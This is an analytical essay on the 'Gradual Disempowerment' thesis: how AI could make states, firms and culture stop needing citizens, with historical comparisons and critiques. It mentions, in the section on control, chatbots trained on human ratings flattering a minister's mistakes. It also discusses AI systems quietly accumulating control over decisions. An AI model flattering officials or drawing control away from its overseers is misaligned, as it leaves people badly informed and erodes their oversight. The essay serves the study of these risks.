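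The timing of institutions does not explain every case. Venezuela had been a major oil exporter for decades when it became a democracy in 1958, and Smith and Waldner note that oil revenue arguably financed its democracy for decades afterwards. Timor-Leste became independent in 2002 with hardly any experience of self-government, and within a few years petroleum was paying for most of its budget. It is a small and young country, but it has held competitive elections and changed governments peacefully even though its citizens pay for very little of their state.

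### How closely a state funded by AI would resemble an oil state

An AI-driven economy would resemble an oil state mainly in that a few firms could produce most of the revenue while most people contributed almost nothing to it. A government in that position could spend generously on supporters and the police without asking the public for money. It would also lose the incentive governments now have to keep people educated and healthy enough to earn taxable incomes.

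Unlike oil states, which own the oil or the company that sells it, a state funded by AI would probably tax private firms. Ross's measure of taxation includes taxes on company profits, so such a state would count as heavily taxed in his data, and heavily taxed states tend to be more democratic. We can't tell from his results whether that pattern would hold if the profits came from firms that employed hardly anybody.

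Those profits would also have owners, who would leave rulers less free than a king with an oilfield. If shares in the firms were spread widely, much of the public would bear a tax on profits and could object to it. If a few people owned the firms, the government would have to bargain with them, much as the elector of Brandenburg bargained with his nobles. Beblawi's condition that rents come from abroad also fails in a country with its own AI companies. He added that condition because he assumed domestic production needed a productive class of people, a reason that would disappear if machines did the producing.

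Other differences suggest that the danger from AI is greater than the history of oil states implies. Oil states still need soldiers, officials and some workers, and rulers have fallen when those people stopped cooperating. In late 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut off most of the shah's exports, and in February 1979 his well-funded army declared itself neutral. A state that could automate its oilfields and its army would have kept both its exports and its military support. Whether to expect such automation is a question about how AI might change policing, administration and war.

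The Gulf monarchies offer a closer parallel, since foreigners with few political rights do most of the private-sector work. Citizens live comfortably but have little political say, which resembles relative disempowerment. Their comfort depends on rulers who choose to share the oil revenue and have few citizens to share it with. Equatorial Guinea, which has had the same president since 1979, grew rich on oil in the 1990s while most of its people remained poor.

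Oil revenue rises and falls, and a fall can lead a government to allow more political competition. After the oil price collapsed in 1986, Algeria cut spending. Riots broke out in 1988, and the government legalised opposition parties the following year, but the army stopped the elections in 1992 when an Islamist party was winning. Revenue from AI might be steadier, especially if AI supplied a growing share of what people buy.

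Finally, every oil state sells to countries whose economies depend on their people's work, and buys weapons, medicines and expertise from them. Those countries have sometimes pressed oil states to reform and sometimes protected their rulers, but they have also given exiles a place to live and a free press to write in. Oil states have always been exceptions among states that need their people. If AI made most states like oil states, citizens would have few such places to turn to.

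## How AI could end the state's dependence on its citizens

Kulveit and his co-authors describe how governments now depend on citizens for tax revenue, for security forces, and for writing and applying the law. A state with oil money can pay soldiers and officials, but it still needs people to do those jobs. Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI to both provide the money and do the jobs, so they think ordinary states could come to need their people even less than oil states do.

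### Revenue

Rich countries raise most of their revenue from people's work, through income tax and social contributions, and from what people buy with their wages. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI companies to replace much of this revenue, making governments less responsive to their citizens.

The switch from taxing wages to taxing capital income would not be smooth. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) finds that a fall in labour's share of income worsens the deficit because governments tax labour more heavily than capital. Suppose a government takes 30 per cent of wages and 15 per cent of capital income, and wages make up 60 per cent of national income. It collects 24 per cent of national income, three-quarters of it from wages. If wages fell to 5 per cent of national income, the same rates would raise just under 16 per cent, and the economy would have to grow by about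 half to make up the difference. In the paper's baseline case, automation raises both output and wages, but the model covers automation that initially saves 20 per cent of the cost of each task, not an economy without workers.

A government whose voters lose their jobs would therefore probably face a budget shortfall before it gained any independence from them. To close the shortfall, it would have to pass new taxes on companies while the unemployed could still vote and attach conditions to those taxes.

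*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) questions whether tax and influence go together even now. It argues that the people with the most political influence often don't pay their fair share of tax, and that free and fair elections coexist with great inequalities of power. If so, people's influence may not fall as much as their tax payments do, but taxing AI companies may also do little to control them.

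### Soldiers and police

An order to fire on a crowd or arrest the opposition has to pass through many people, any of whom can refuse, delay or do the job badly. AI could identify organisers through surveillance before a protest begins and, eventually, operate weapons without a crew. Rulers would then have less reason to fear a mutiny or a revolt, since revolts tend to succeed when the security forces stand aside, as Iran's army did in 1979.

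Suppose a crackdown needs ten units, and each has a 90 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, all ten obey only about a third of the time. If one operator with the same 90 per cent chance of obeying controls ten machines instead, all ten act 90 per cent of the time. Real soldiers watch one another rather than deciding independently, so refusal can spread quickly or never start.

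On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops and police to the National Assembly, which had the power to lift it. *Special Note*, an English version of the Constitutional Court's verdict, records that he told the special forces' commander to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. Some members climbed over a wall to get in, and the Assembly voted to end martial law. The court said the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders only passively. It removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025 (Sobhan, 2025, *South Korean court upholds impeachment of Yoon Suk Yeol*).

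The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader* notes that the paratroopers who hesitated in 2024 had grown up with films and novels about the country's years of military rule. The soldiers who put down the Gwangju uprising in 1980 had no such memories and obeyed, so a ruler's need for human soldiers makes refusal possible but doesn't guarantee it. Even in 2024, the police chief, Cho Ji-ho, sent officers to keep lawmakers out of the chamber, and the court later removed him for it, Newsday (2025) reports.

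The Council on Foreign Relations' *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea* credits the Assembly and the court. This fits the argument about soldiers, because the Assembly could act only once enough members had reached the chamber, and machines that obeyed the president would have kept them out. Designers could build machines to refuse unlawful orders, but somebody would have to specify in advance which orders were unlawful, and Yoon claimed his were lawful.

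### Law

States also need people to write and apply laws. Legislators have to understand a bill well enough to defend it, and a caseworker or judge decides how it applies to a particular person. A caseworker can overlook a late form, and a jury can refuse to convict. Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI to take over much of this work and think laws could become too complicated for people to follow. Citizens would lose the protection of an official's judgement and struggle to object to rules they could not understand.

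In Australia, a much simpler technology removed some of that protection. In the mid-2010s the welfare department automated its checks of benefit payments against tax records, in a scheme known as Robodebt. The software spread each person's yearly earnings evenly over the year, then demanded money back from people whose earnings had actually varied. Staff had made about 20,000 such checks a year, while the automated system sent about 20,000 letters a week. It billed more than 400,000 people unlawfully. The government conceded a test case in 2019 and in September 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The victims eventually got redress through the courts, but it took years and required lawyers who could explain the error.

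The worry about unreadable laws is weaker than the worry about discretion. Few voters read tax law today. They rely on journalists, lawyers and opposition parties to read it for them, and AI could make that help much cheaper. But the help would be of little use if the same few AI systems drafted, applied and explained the law, because nobody could check them independently.

### Why states would adopt AI anyway

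Of the reasons a state might stop depending on its citizens, rivalry with other states leaves it the least choice. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud borrows an example from the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Prussia's elites did not want an educated population, but armies of musketeers needed one, so competition forced them to accept it. Duvenaud suggests that competition between armies of machines could force states to do the reverse. Prussia's schools are a doubtful example, because Frederick II mostly wanted them to produce obedient villagers. But states do copy armies that beat them.

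Competition between countries puts the most pressure to automate on armies and intelligence agencies. A country that kept human judges would spend more than one that automated its courts, but it's hard to see how this would make it lose a war. Wiblin doubted that competition would be fierce enough to make a prime minister take away people's freedoms. Duvenaud accepted that leaders might coordinate to avoid the problem, but cited the Prussian story as evidence that competition could be strong enough.

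Cheaper, faster administration appeals to citizens as well as ministers, since people who have waited months for a permit would like an answer in minutes. Kulveit and his co-authors add a motive that applies mainly to rulers, who would not have to worry about AI staff forming rival power bases. Rulers who rely on people have to contend with generals who plot, ministries that stall and civil servants who leak, whereas software has no family to enrich or faction to lead.

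Rulers have been wrong about this before. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how China's Tang emperors began sending military orders through palace eunuchs after a great rebellion in the eighth century, because the civil service was too slow. The eunuchs started as messengers, then decided which reports the emperor saw first, and eventually had more power than the chancellor.

An AI system might gain the same position without ambition, and its supplier may have views of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic did roughly what a reluctant officer might have done, but a government can replace a supplier more easily than an army.

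### What governments have handed over so far

Most current uses of AI in government replace only parts of jobs. In May 2025 the British government announced that a tool called Consult had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Officials checked the results and found them nearly identical to their own, and the government hoped that wider use would save 75,000 days of work a year. The tool assists officials, but it also affects one of the ways citizens address their government. If officials stop checking the results, ministers will see only a machine's summary of what people wrote.

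In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement and said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders, to stop corruption. The decree left Rama responsible for Diella, so a person is still legally accountable for its decisions, but how much he actually controls them depends on whether anyone examines them.

In London, police cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and led to 962 arrests. Officers still decide whether to stop a person the software flags, but the software replaces the many officers who would otherwise have to stand in the street and recognise people. This removes a practical limit on how many people the police can look for at once.

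The most advanced military example comes from the war in Ukraine. In July 2025 Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade said it had taken a Russian position and captured its soldiers using only drones and ground robots. People steered the machines remotely, so the operation still needed soldiers, but fewer of them had to be present. If a state used such machines against a crowd, people in the crowd could not plead with an operator several kilometres away.

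The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to draft laws, track their effects and suggest amendments, and expected this to make legislation up to 70 per cent faster. The Emirates have no elected legislature that can block laws, so their citizens had little influence to lose, which makes the American case more interesting. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that a presenter had told staff it could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing. Staff would still edit and approve the drafts, and courts can still strike the rules down. But an official who approves a finished draft shapes the rule less, and learns less about it, than one who writes it.

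### Needing citizens and controlling the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* conflates whether a government still needs its citizens with whether its leaders still control it, but the answers can differ. For example, Tang emperors who had lost control to the eunuchs still ruled a state that depended on peasants for grain and soldiers. A dictator with an automated economy and a loyal robot army would have complete control and need hardly anyone.

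Duvenaud thinks a government's need for its people matters far more than whether humans or machines run it. He says a government of machines would not frighten him much if people were still indispensable in some important roles, but a human government that could do without him would. In his view, even the worst regimes killed only a fraction of their people because they needed the rest. That need gives people very little protection, though. Cambodia's rulers, whom he mentions, needed farmers and still caused the deaths of about a fifth of the population or more in under four years.

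Niu's article on control separates the right to decide from the capacity to process information. A minister can approve a polished draft in a minute, while reconstructing the evidence behind it might take a week, so approval becomes a habit. Control then passes to whatever system chose the documents and wrote the draft, though the minister still signs. Britain's monarchy lost control in a similarly undramatic way. The king formally approves every act of Parliament, but no monarch has refused one since 1708.

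Niu also compares AI systems with Zhao Gao, a chancellor of the Qin dynasty who presented a deer at court, called it a horse, and later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so a chatbot may endorse a minister's mistake. The comparison is loose, because Zhao Gao frightened officials into agreeing with him while a flattering chatbot agrees with the ruler, but both leave the ruler badly informed.

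Niu tests part of this with data on a range of countries from 2016 to 2024. After allowing for growth in AI activity, countries with more capable and digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures. These governments may have absorbed their mistakes quietly, or they may have made fewer of them. Niu acknowledges the ambiguity and calls the test a plausibility probe.

The distinction helps with the two outcomes that Kulveit and his co-authors sketch. In the relative version, the state may work better than ever, with good services and regular elections, but the elections decide little. Duvenaud imagines voters who fear for their jobs and keep electing candidates who promise to put humans first, but no government has a workable way to slow automation. He remarks that nobody ever held a referendum on building nuclear weapons. Swiss voters did reject a ban on them in 1962, but no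 nuclear power asked its people first. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts something similar for around 2049, with institutions removing human judgement as an expensive bottleneck while people keep their votes and official titles. The relative outcome is mainly a loss of control, and it could happen in a state that still needed workers.

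In the absolute version, the state regards people as a cost and a risk to be managed. Duvenaud imagines citizens who live on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. With plenty of free time and no other way to get richer, they would campaign constantly for larger payments to their own group. Governments now tolerate strikes and blockades partly because most people have to go back to work. If a third of the population could protest every day, he expects states to restrict protest in order to survive, with no loss to the economy. This outcome depends on the state no longer needing those people's work, because the restrictions would otherwise be expensive.

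### Whether elections and courts would last

People often keep rights after the reasons for granting them are gone. In 1971 the United States lowered the voting age to 18, after a campaign that used the slogan "old enough to fight, old enough to vote". It stopped conscripting young men in 1973, but 18-year-olds can still vote.

Elections may also survive because politicians find them useful. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued in 1991 that parties accept defeat because they expect another chance to win, which is usually better than fighting. This incentive doesn't depend on anyone needing the voters' labour, but it could preserve elections without preserving everyone's right to vote. British parties took turns in office in the eighteenth century, when only a small minority of men could vote.

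Some legal scholarship assumes that democratic control will survive. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a corporate form for AI agents, the A-corp, and considers the objection that successful A-corps would accumulate resources and hasten human disempowerment. It recommends redistribution for the economic losses and political remedies for the rest, because humans "will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". Kulveit and his co-authors could accept that people will formally keep these powers and still doubt that governments would respond to the public.

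They could also reply to the American example that young people who no longer faced conscription still worked and paid taxes. As with pensioners, the historical record can't show whether rights would survive in a state that needs almost nobody.

Wiblin put it to Duvenaud that Britain would surely not cancel elections as soon as AI had taken people's jobs. Duvenaud agreed, but he expects support for democracy, and people's ability to resist, to weaken slowly. He cites Canada, where he thinks pandemic lockdowns would have lasted longer if the economy had not needed people to go out. Canadian truckers who opposed a vaccine rule also occupied the centre of Ottawa for weeks in early 2022, and he points out that protesters in an automated economy would not have trucks.

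The truckers' protest only partly supports him. Their trucks made them hard to ignore, but the government invoked emergency powers, banks froze some protesters' accounts, and police cleared the streets within about three weeks, even though the country needed truckers. In January 2024, almost two years after the protest ended, a federal court ruled that the government's use of those powers had been unreasonable. The protesters no longer had trucks in the street, so the ruling was not a result of their leverage.

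Courts have no troops of their own, so their rulings protect people who have no other power only when officials carry them out. Police and soldiers who can refuse orders therefore matter more directly to courts and elections than workers or taxpayers do. A country would probably keep its elections for a long time if AI did most office work but the state still needed thousands of people to agree before it could use force. Automating the police and army first would be more dangerous, even if nearly everyone still had a job.

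## How losses in one system weaken the others

If courts and elections keep working, people could use them to protect their influence elsewhere. Voters who lost their wages could elect a government that taxed AI companies, and people who disliked AI-generated news could demand limits on it. Kulveit and his co-authors raise this objection to their own argument, because societies normally expect the economy, culture and the state to restrain one another.

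"Gradual Disempowerment" gives three reasons to doubt that people can rely on one system to correct another. Influence between the systems can harm people as easily as help them. Using one system to correct another also makes people more dependent on the one doing the correcting. Finally, the incentives to replace people act on the economy, culture and the state at once, so there may be no healthy system left to repair the others.

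### Influence in six directions

An appendix to *Gradual Disempowerment* describes the ways each of the three systems can affect the other two. The table pairs them with examples, some of them historical.

| Direction | Main channels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Economy to culture | Advertising, sponsorship, media ownership | Tobacco advertising made smoking look glamorous |
| Economy to state | Lobbying, donations, corruption | Tobacco companies lobbied against limits on smoking |
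| State to economy | Property law, contracts, regulation | Legislators decide whether an AI system may own property |
| State to culture | Schools, censorship, public funding | Chile's new schools taught Catholic doctrine after the 1859 rebellion |
| Culture to state | Public opinion, votes, protest | Women's organisations campaigned for the vote in New Zealand |
| Culture to economy | Tastes, attitudes to work | A stigma against an industry makes it hard to recruit |

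Each of these channels can also work against people's interests. Kulveit and his co-authors cite the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to influence both governments and public attitudes. In 1954, American cigarette makers took out newspaper advertisements questioning the early evidence linking smoking to lung cancer, and they kept disputing it in public for decades.

But doctors and campaigners used the same channels against the industry. Governments taxed cigarettes and restricted advertising, smoking lost its prestige, and the share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to about 12 per cent in 2022. The example supports the claim that the channels are neutral, but it doesn't show that harmful influence usually prevails. The decline took about half a century, even though tobacco companies supplied only a small part of the American government's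 revenue and did not run the newspapers. AI companies might supply a much larger share of revenue and also control major media. Kulveit and his co-authors point out that companies investing heavily in advanced AI already own most of the largest social media sites.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the damage starts in culture, where people form the values they use to govern everything else. Bad culture produces bad politics, which produces bad regulation, which speeds up AI adoption and damages culture further. The paper claims this has already begun because recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections, but it cites only a 2014 essay. In a later study, researchers changed how Facebook and Instagram ordered some users' feeds for three months during the 2020 American election and found no significant effect on polarisation. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that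 the decline can begin in any of the three systems, which is easier to defend.

### A basic income as a shifted burden

Kulveit and his co-authors say a burden has shifted when people use one system to correct another and end up depending more on the system doing the correcting. Their main example is redistribution.

Suppose a nurse earns 40,000 a year and pays 10,000 in tax. The government would lose that money if she stopped working, so it has a reason to keep her healthy, trained and reasonably content. If AI then takes over her job, and the government taxes the AI companies' profits and pays her a basic income of 25,000, she has only 5,000 a year less to spend. But the government no longer needs her work for revenue, and she relies on it for her income, which it can cut by changing the budget.

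Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that people's influence depends much on paying tax. He mentions Mitt Romney's remarks in the 2012 presidential campaign about the 47 per cent of Americans who paid no federal income tax but could still vote. In his view, ordinary people have leverage because they can strike, rebel or refuse to turn up for work. This shifts the argument's emphasis from tax to work but doesn't change its conclusion, because a nurse who loses her job to AI can no longer strike either.

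Every welfare state shifts a burden in this way. Danes depend on their government for pensions, health care and unemployment benefits, yet Denmark remains one of the world's most secure democracies. Dependence on the state becomes dangerous only if the state also stops needing its citizens. The basic-income case therefore relies on AI replacing taxpayers, officials and soldiers at about the same time.

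A basic income would also do little to slow automation. In the model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving but bears only a fraction of the sales lost when that worker spends less. Suppose replacing a worker saves the firm 10 and costs its industry of ten equal firms 30 in sales. The firm loses 3 in sales and comes out 7 ahead, while the industry as a whole is 20 worse off. A basic income would raise living standards and total spending, but because people receive it whether or not they have a job, it wouldn't change what the firm gains by replacing a worker.

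For the payments to last, the government must, among other things, be able to tax the profits. In the British example in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), income tax revenue shrinks as wages disappear, so Britain could fund its safety net only with a levy on the profits that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic book abroad. Ordinary corporate taxes would be hard to collect because companies can move profits and intellectual property between countries. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites research recommending levies on activity or on unusually high returns instead. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) accordingly counts only the share of AI's gains that public institutions can direct.

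The payment would also have to grow with the economy. A basic income that started at 20 per cent of output per person and rose only with prices would fall below 8 per cent after ten years of 10 per cent growth. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) suggests linking the payment to total output or to the stock of capital.

The hardest condition to meet is stopping the government from cutting payments to people it doesn't need. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing the units of text that AI models process, and urges legislators to act before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Acting early helps only if the law is hard to repeal, since a later government could keep the tax and abolish the payments.

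Giving people shares might be safer than giving them cash. Julian Le Grand, a British social policy scholar, has proposed universal basic capital, which would give every citizen a stake in companies. This would make people less dependent on ministers, because a shareholder's legal claim does not depend on each year's budget. But they would still need the state's courts and police to enforce that claim.

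*Gradual Disempowerment* describes two other shifts more briefly. A state that regulates AI-made culture to protect its citizens gains power over what they hear. Giving voters more direct control of the state protects them from officials, but it makes the state more vulnerable to AI's influence on voters' opinions.

### The same incentives everywhere

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws the economic part of the scenario as a flowchart in which capable AI leads to widespread use, then to lost jobs, and finally to people who cannot afford to live. If that were the whole scenario, a reliable state could prevent the last step by supporting people's incomes.

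Kulveit and his co-authors think the state will be under pressure too, and they point to incentives that already exist. AI companies have a financial reason to oppose some regulation, governments compete in AI research, and some people who have intense relationships with chatbots are trying to reduce the stigma around those relationships.

But these incentives are weaker for courts and schools than for firms and armies. If courts and schools change later, people could use them to protect themselves in the meantime.

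### How fast people would have to repair the damage

Losses in one system could permanently weaken the others, depending on how fast the damage spreads and how fast people repair it. *Gradual Disempowerment* does not estimate either rate, so the following calculation uses invented numbers for illustration.

Suppose people start with 100 points of influence over the economy and 100 over the state. AI takes 1 point a year from each. Every year people also lose, in each system, a further 5 per cent of whatever they are missing in the other. Poorer citizens have less sway over politicians, for example, and a less responsive state does less to protect incomes. Against this, people use each system to win back a fraction r of what they are missing in the other. If both systems have the same rates, a loss of L points this year becomes next year

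L + 1 + 0.05L − rL

| Won back each year | Points missing after 10 years | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 in each | No influence left in year 37 |
| 3 per cent in each | 11 in each | No influence left in year 56 |
| 7 per cent in each | 9 in each | Loss levels off at 50 points |
| 10 per cent in each | 8 in each | Loss levels off at 20 points |
| 10 per cent in the economy, nothing in the state | 8 in the economy, 12 in the state | No influence over the state left in year 50 |

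When the rates are equal, the loss levels off if people win back more than 5 per cent a year and otherwise grows until nothing remains. When the rates differ, it levels off only if

r_E × r_S > s_E × s_S

r_E and r_S are the fractions of lost influence that people win back each year in the economy and the state, and s_E and s_S are the fractions that spread into each from the other. The bottom row of the table resembles the basic-income case. The state does a lot to restore people's position in the economy, but nothing restores their position in the state, so r_S is zero and no amount of redistribution is enough.

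Kavadar, Demirci and Isik (2026), in *Near-critical interior dynamics in a model of state–society interaction*, studied a related model that doesn't involve AI. The state and society each limit the other's power, and both can keep some as long as the product of the two effects stays below 1. As the product approaches 1, they still reach a balance, but more and more slowly. The invented example behaves similarly near its own threshold. After ten years, the societies that win back 3 and 7 per cent are only 2 points apart, so people would struggle to tell which one they lived in, although people in one will lose everything and people in the other will keep half.

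Both models use fixed rates, but in real societies the rates would change. Kulveit and his co-authors give reasons to expect repair to weaken as AI spreads. However, people might also try harder to win back influence as they lose more of it. Mutual reinforcement can make the loss permanent, but only if damage spreads faster than people can repair it.

### Whether people would resist

In an August 2026 critique, Jedlička says he thinks people would resist, and that gradual scenarios leave out the social mechanisms of resistance. He points to the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Hollywood writers who struck in 2023 partly to limit studios' use of AI. He expects societies to divide into people who depend on the AI industry and people it has displaced, with countries taking different paths depending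 on their institutions. Fear of advanced AI might change the technology's course before it arrives, a possibility he calls a social singularity.

Kulveit and his co-authors allow for some corrective feedback. Their appendix includes reforms and revolutions that begin with changes in culture, but they don't say when this feedback would succeed. A commenter on the online post *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* had already asked for detailed examples of how a state might look in five years.

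Jedlička's critique shows that the paper's outcome is less certain than its tone suggests, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. The British government sent troops against the machine-breakers and made their offence punishable by death, and mechanisation continued. The Hollywood writers won limits on AI because studios needed their scripts, which is the kind of leverage that Kulveit and his co-authors expect people to lose. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that he has not worked out when each mechanism would be decisive. His examples suggest that resistance has the best chance while employers and governments still need people.

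### Why people might not act together

Kulveit and his co-authors doubt that people would coordinate even if they noticed what was happening, because companies that profit from automation would spend some of the money on swaying governments and the public. AI could also give governments more influence over what people believe, which would make it harder for people to organise. Mowshowitz thinks that limiting the use of AI would be much harder than pausing its development, because nations, firms and individuals would all compete to use it.

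Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, expects coordination to be fairly easy because only a few states and companies lead in AI, governments can regulate the companies, and rivals who deal with one another repeatedly can reward restraint. He also thinks a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, perhaps with help from AI. Because the leaders are few, they can protect themselves more easily, but they would also have the least reason to restore everyone else's influence.

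When Davidson tries to build the strongest version of the scenario, he suggests why people might not object. The AI systems in this version don't seek power but serve people imperfectly, and people adopt beliefs that justify using them, such as that it's fine for AI to pursue its own preferences or that what happens in 20 years is not their concern. Those who disagree use less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of resources shrinks.

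Specialists could also miss the danger if each relies on a system they know less well. Another commenter on the online post calls this a "god of the gaps," in which an economist might count on the state to redistribute income while a political scientist counts on growth to keep voters secure.

A fall in pay is easy to notice, and a basic income would relieve it. Once people could pay their bills again, few might protest losing leverage they had rarely needed to use.

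## Why the authors say aligning each AI with its operator is not enough

Much AI safety research aims to make every AI system reliably do what its operator wants. Kulveit and his co-authors don't think this would prevent the losses they describe. That reliability would seem to leave humans in charge, and people who had lost their leverage over employers and governments might still hope that the AI systems would protect them.

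### What the paper says

*Gradual Disempowerment* states in its executive summary that "methods of aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient". It adds, in its later discussion of remedies, that society can drift away from human interests "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals". For example, an AI system that runs a warehouse might have the goal of moving parcels as cheaply as possible. It could fully meet that goal while people in the surrounding town lost their jobs, because the goal didn't take the town into account.

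Neither passage argues for its claim. The chapters on the economy, culture and the state explain why institutions might stop needing people, but they don't cover how much would change if every AI system were obedient. Duvenaud came close to admitting this in his August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that he and his co-authors were trying to work out in detail how people would lose control if they had aligned AI, and that they had "just started thinking about this". They were working with Gideon Futerman, a researcher on the AI safety training programme MATS, to describe how people who could still modify or shut down their AI systems might build institutions that didn't serve them.

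### The argument in steps

The rest of the paper supplies most of the premises for an argument, although the authors never set it out in this form:

1. Firms and states, rather than private individuals, will operate most of the powerful AI systems.
2. Firms and states serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and consent.
3. An obedient AI system carries out its institution's aims and does the work that people used to do, so the institution needs people less.
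4. Firms and states that refuse to replace people lose ground to those that replace them.
5. So people lose influence over firms and states even if every AI system obeys its operator.

No AI system has to lie, disobey or want anything for itself at any step.

The argument depends most on the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need them. If the claim is true, some of people's protection has come from institutions' dependence on staff who might refuse an order, and obedient AI removes that protection. If it were false, and voters, customers and owners controlled institutions entirely through their decisions, obedient AI would be good news, because ministers could be sure that officials were applying a law as Parliament intended, and shareholders could be sure that managers weren't wasting their money.

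The historical evidence is strongest for rulers' need to avoid revolt and weakest for their need for workers. The argument about obedience is therefore more convincing when AI replaces soldiers and police than when it replaces accountants.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models bargaining between humans and an AI with goals of its own, and gives a more exact condition for when being needed protects people. Humans' bargaining position protects them only while the AI's dependence on them plus its losses from conflict exceed the share of output that humans need.

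The same condition makes sense for a state. Suppose a government would lose 30 per cent of national output if people stopped cooperating, and fighting them would take up another 10 per cent. If people need 20 per cent of output to live decently, they are safe, because supporting them takes less than the 40 per cent the government would otherwise lose. Obedient AI workers might cut the first figure to 8 per cent, and obedient AI police might cut the second to 4. The government would then lose only 12 per cent without people's cooperation, which is less than the 20 per cent needed to support them.

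Obedience also makes AI more attractive to institutions. Rulers may prefer software to officials who plot or leak, but Kulveit and his co-authors say this advantage depends on the AI systems being "successfully controlled". A company whose AI system occasionally deletes customer records will keep people to check its work, but it has less reason to once the system is reliable. Progress on intent alignment could therefore speed up the replacement of people. The paper doesn't spell this out, and the risk isn't a good reason to prefer unreliable AI, which would bring its own dangers.

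### Who the operator is

The claim that institutions will operate most powerful AI applies even to chatbots that anyone can use, because the company that provides a chatbot also writes principles that limit what it will do for its users. OpenAI calls its principles the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its principles a constitution.

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he became interested in the subject partly by asking people at AI companies how an aligned AI would come to be running a country. He thought the government would ask for a version that never refused its orders, that the companies would have to provide it, and that everyone else would get a restricted civilian version.

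Some restrictions are uncontroversial, such as stopping a chatbot from helping people build bombs. But Duvenaud asks what would happen to a user who wanted help organising a very effective protest or opposing a government for good reasons. He also imagines politicians winning votes by adding a line to the AI's instructions that puts a favoured group first. He mentions the American executive order of July 2025 against "woke AI" as an early sign, although it covers only AI systems that federal agencies buy.

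He expects people to have AI that is fully on their side only if they own the machines it runs on. This makes him more enthusiastic about open models, which anyone can download and modify, though he worries that people could use them to make biological weapons. If open models stayed nearly as capable as the best private ones and ordinary people could afford to run them, firms and states would have less of an advantage. A few companies already decide what most people's AI systems will and won't do, which supports the premise about operators fairly well.

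### Advocates without power

In an interview published in March 2025 on his AI safety podcast, Daniel Filan raised the natural objection that people will own the AI systems, so if something bad is about to happen, they can tell their AI to prevent it. Duvenaud replied by comparing people to monkeys with excellent animal rights activists. The activists care about the monkeys, understand the law and have won them some parks, but they usually aren't very powerful, and their resources don't grow as those of companies and states do. He thought people with perfectly aligned AI representatives would still lose their place, but more slowly.

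Suppose that people's AI representatives start with half of all resources and increase them by 2 per cent a year, while everyone else's grow by 5 per cent. After 50 years the representatives have 2.7 times as much as they began with, but their share has fallen from 50 per cent to 19. The people are richer and nobody has betrayed them, but they have undergone what *Gradual Disempowerment* calls relative disempowerment.

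Filan pointed out that if all AI systems were aligned with humans, the right comparison would be a world in which every human was an animal rights activist. This is a strong reply. Activists struggle because most people are busy with other things, such as building houses where monkeys live. Duvenaud answered that if protecting people slowed growth, people would be in an unstable position, with no way to strike or stage a coup if things went wrong. His answer explains why a bad outcome would be hard to reverse, but not why AI systems that all worked for people would produce one. To explain that, he has to assume that many of the systems would work for institutions instead.

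His example of online video shows how competition can defeat good intentions. Many viewers regret the time they spend on clickbait, and its producers know this. A producer who switches to longer educational videos gets fewer views. If every producer had an aligned AI, each system could honestly report that clickbait pays better, and the same videos would make money as before. The example doesn't consider that viewers could use their own AI systems to avoid clickbait.

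*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues for the general principle that AI systems aligned one by one can still form a harmful collective, because the result depends on how they interact with one another and with institutions. This principle shows only that aligning each system doesn't guarantee a good result. To show that a bad result is likely, Kulveit and his co-authors need their claims about competition and about institutions' dependence on people.

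Competition could have this effect well before AI systems work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams win business because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well than purely human work would, they will do more and more of the important work. This could happen even if every assistant does what the people on its team ask.

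### Leaders who serve their institutions

So far the argument shows that most people could lose influence, but presidents and chief executives would still give the orders. If obedient AI made these leaders more powerful, the result would be a concentration of power rather than the disempowerment of humanity.

Kulveit argues that leaders already serve their institutions more than they direct them. A chief executive who kept thousands of unnecessary staff at the expense of profits would probably lose the job to someone who didn't. In the online discussion of the paper, one author added that many chief executives don't really understand most of what goes on in their companies. Duvenaud makes a similar point about politics. He is less afraid of a particular party seizing power permanently than of competition forcing any party that wins to disempower the population. On this view, an AI system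 that obeys the head of an institution mostly ends up doing what the institution needs to survive.

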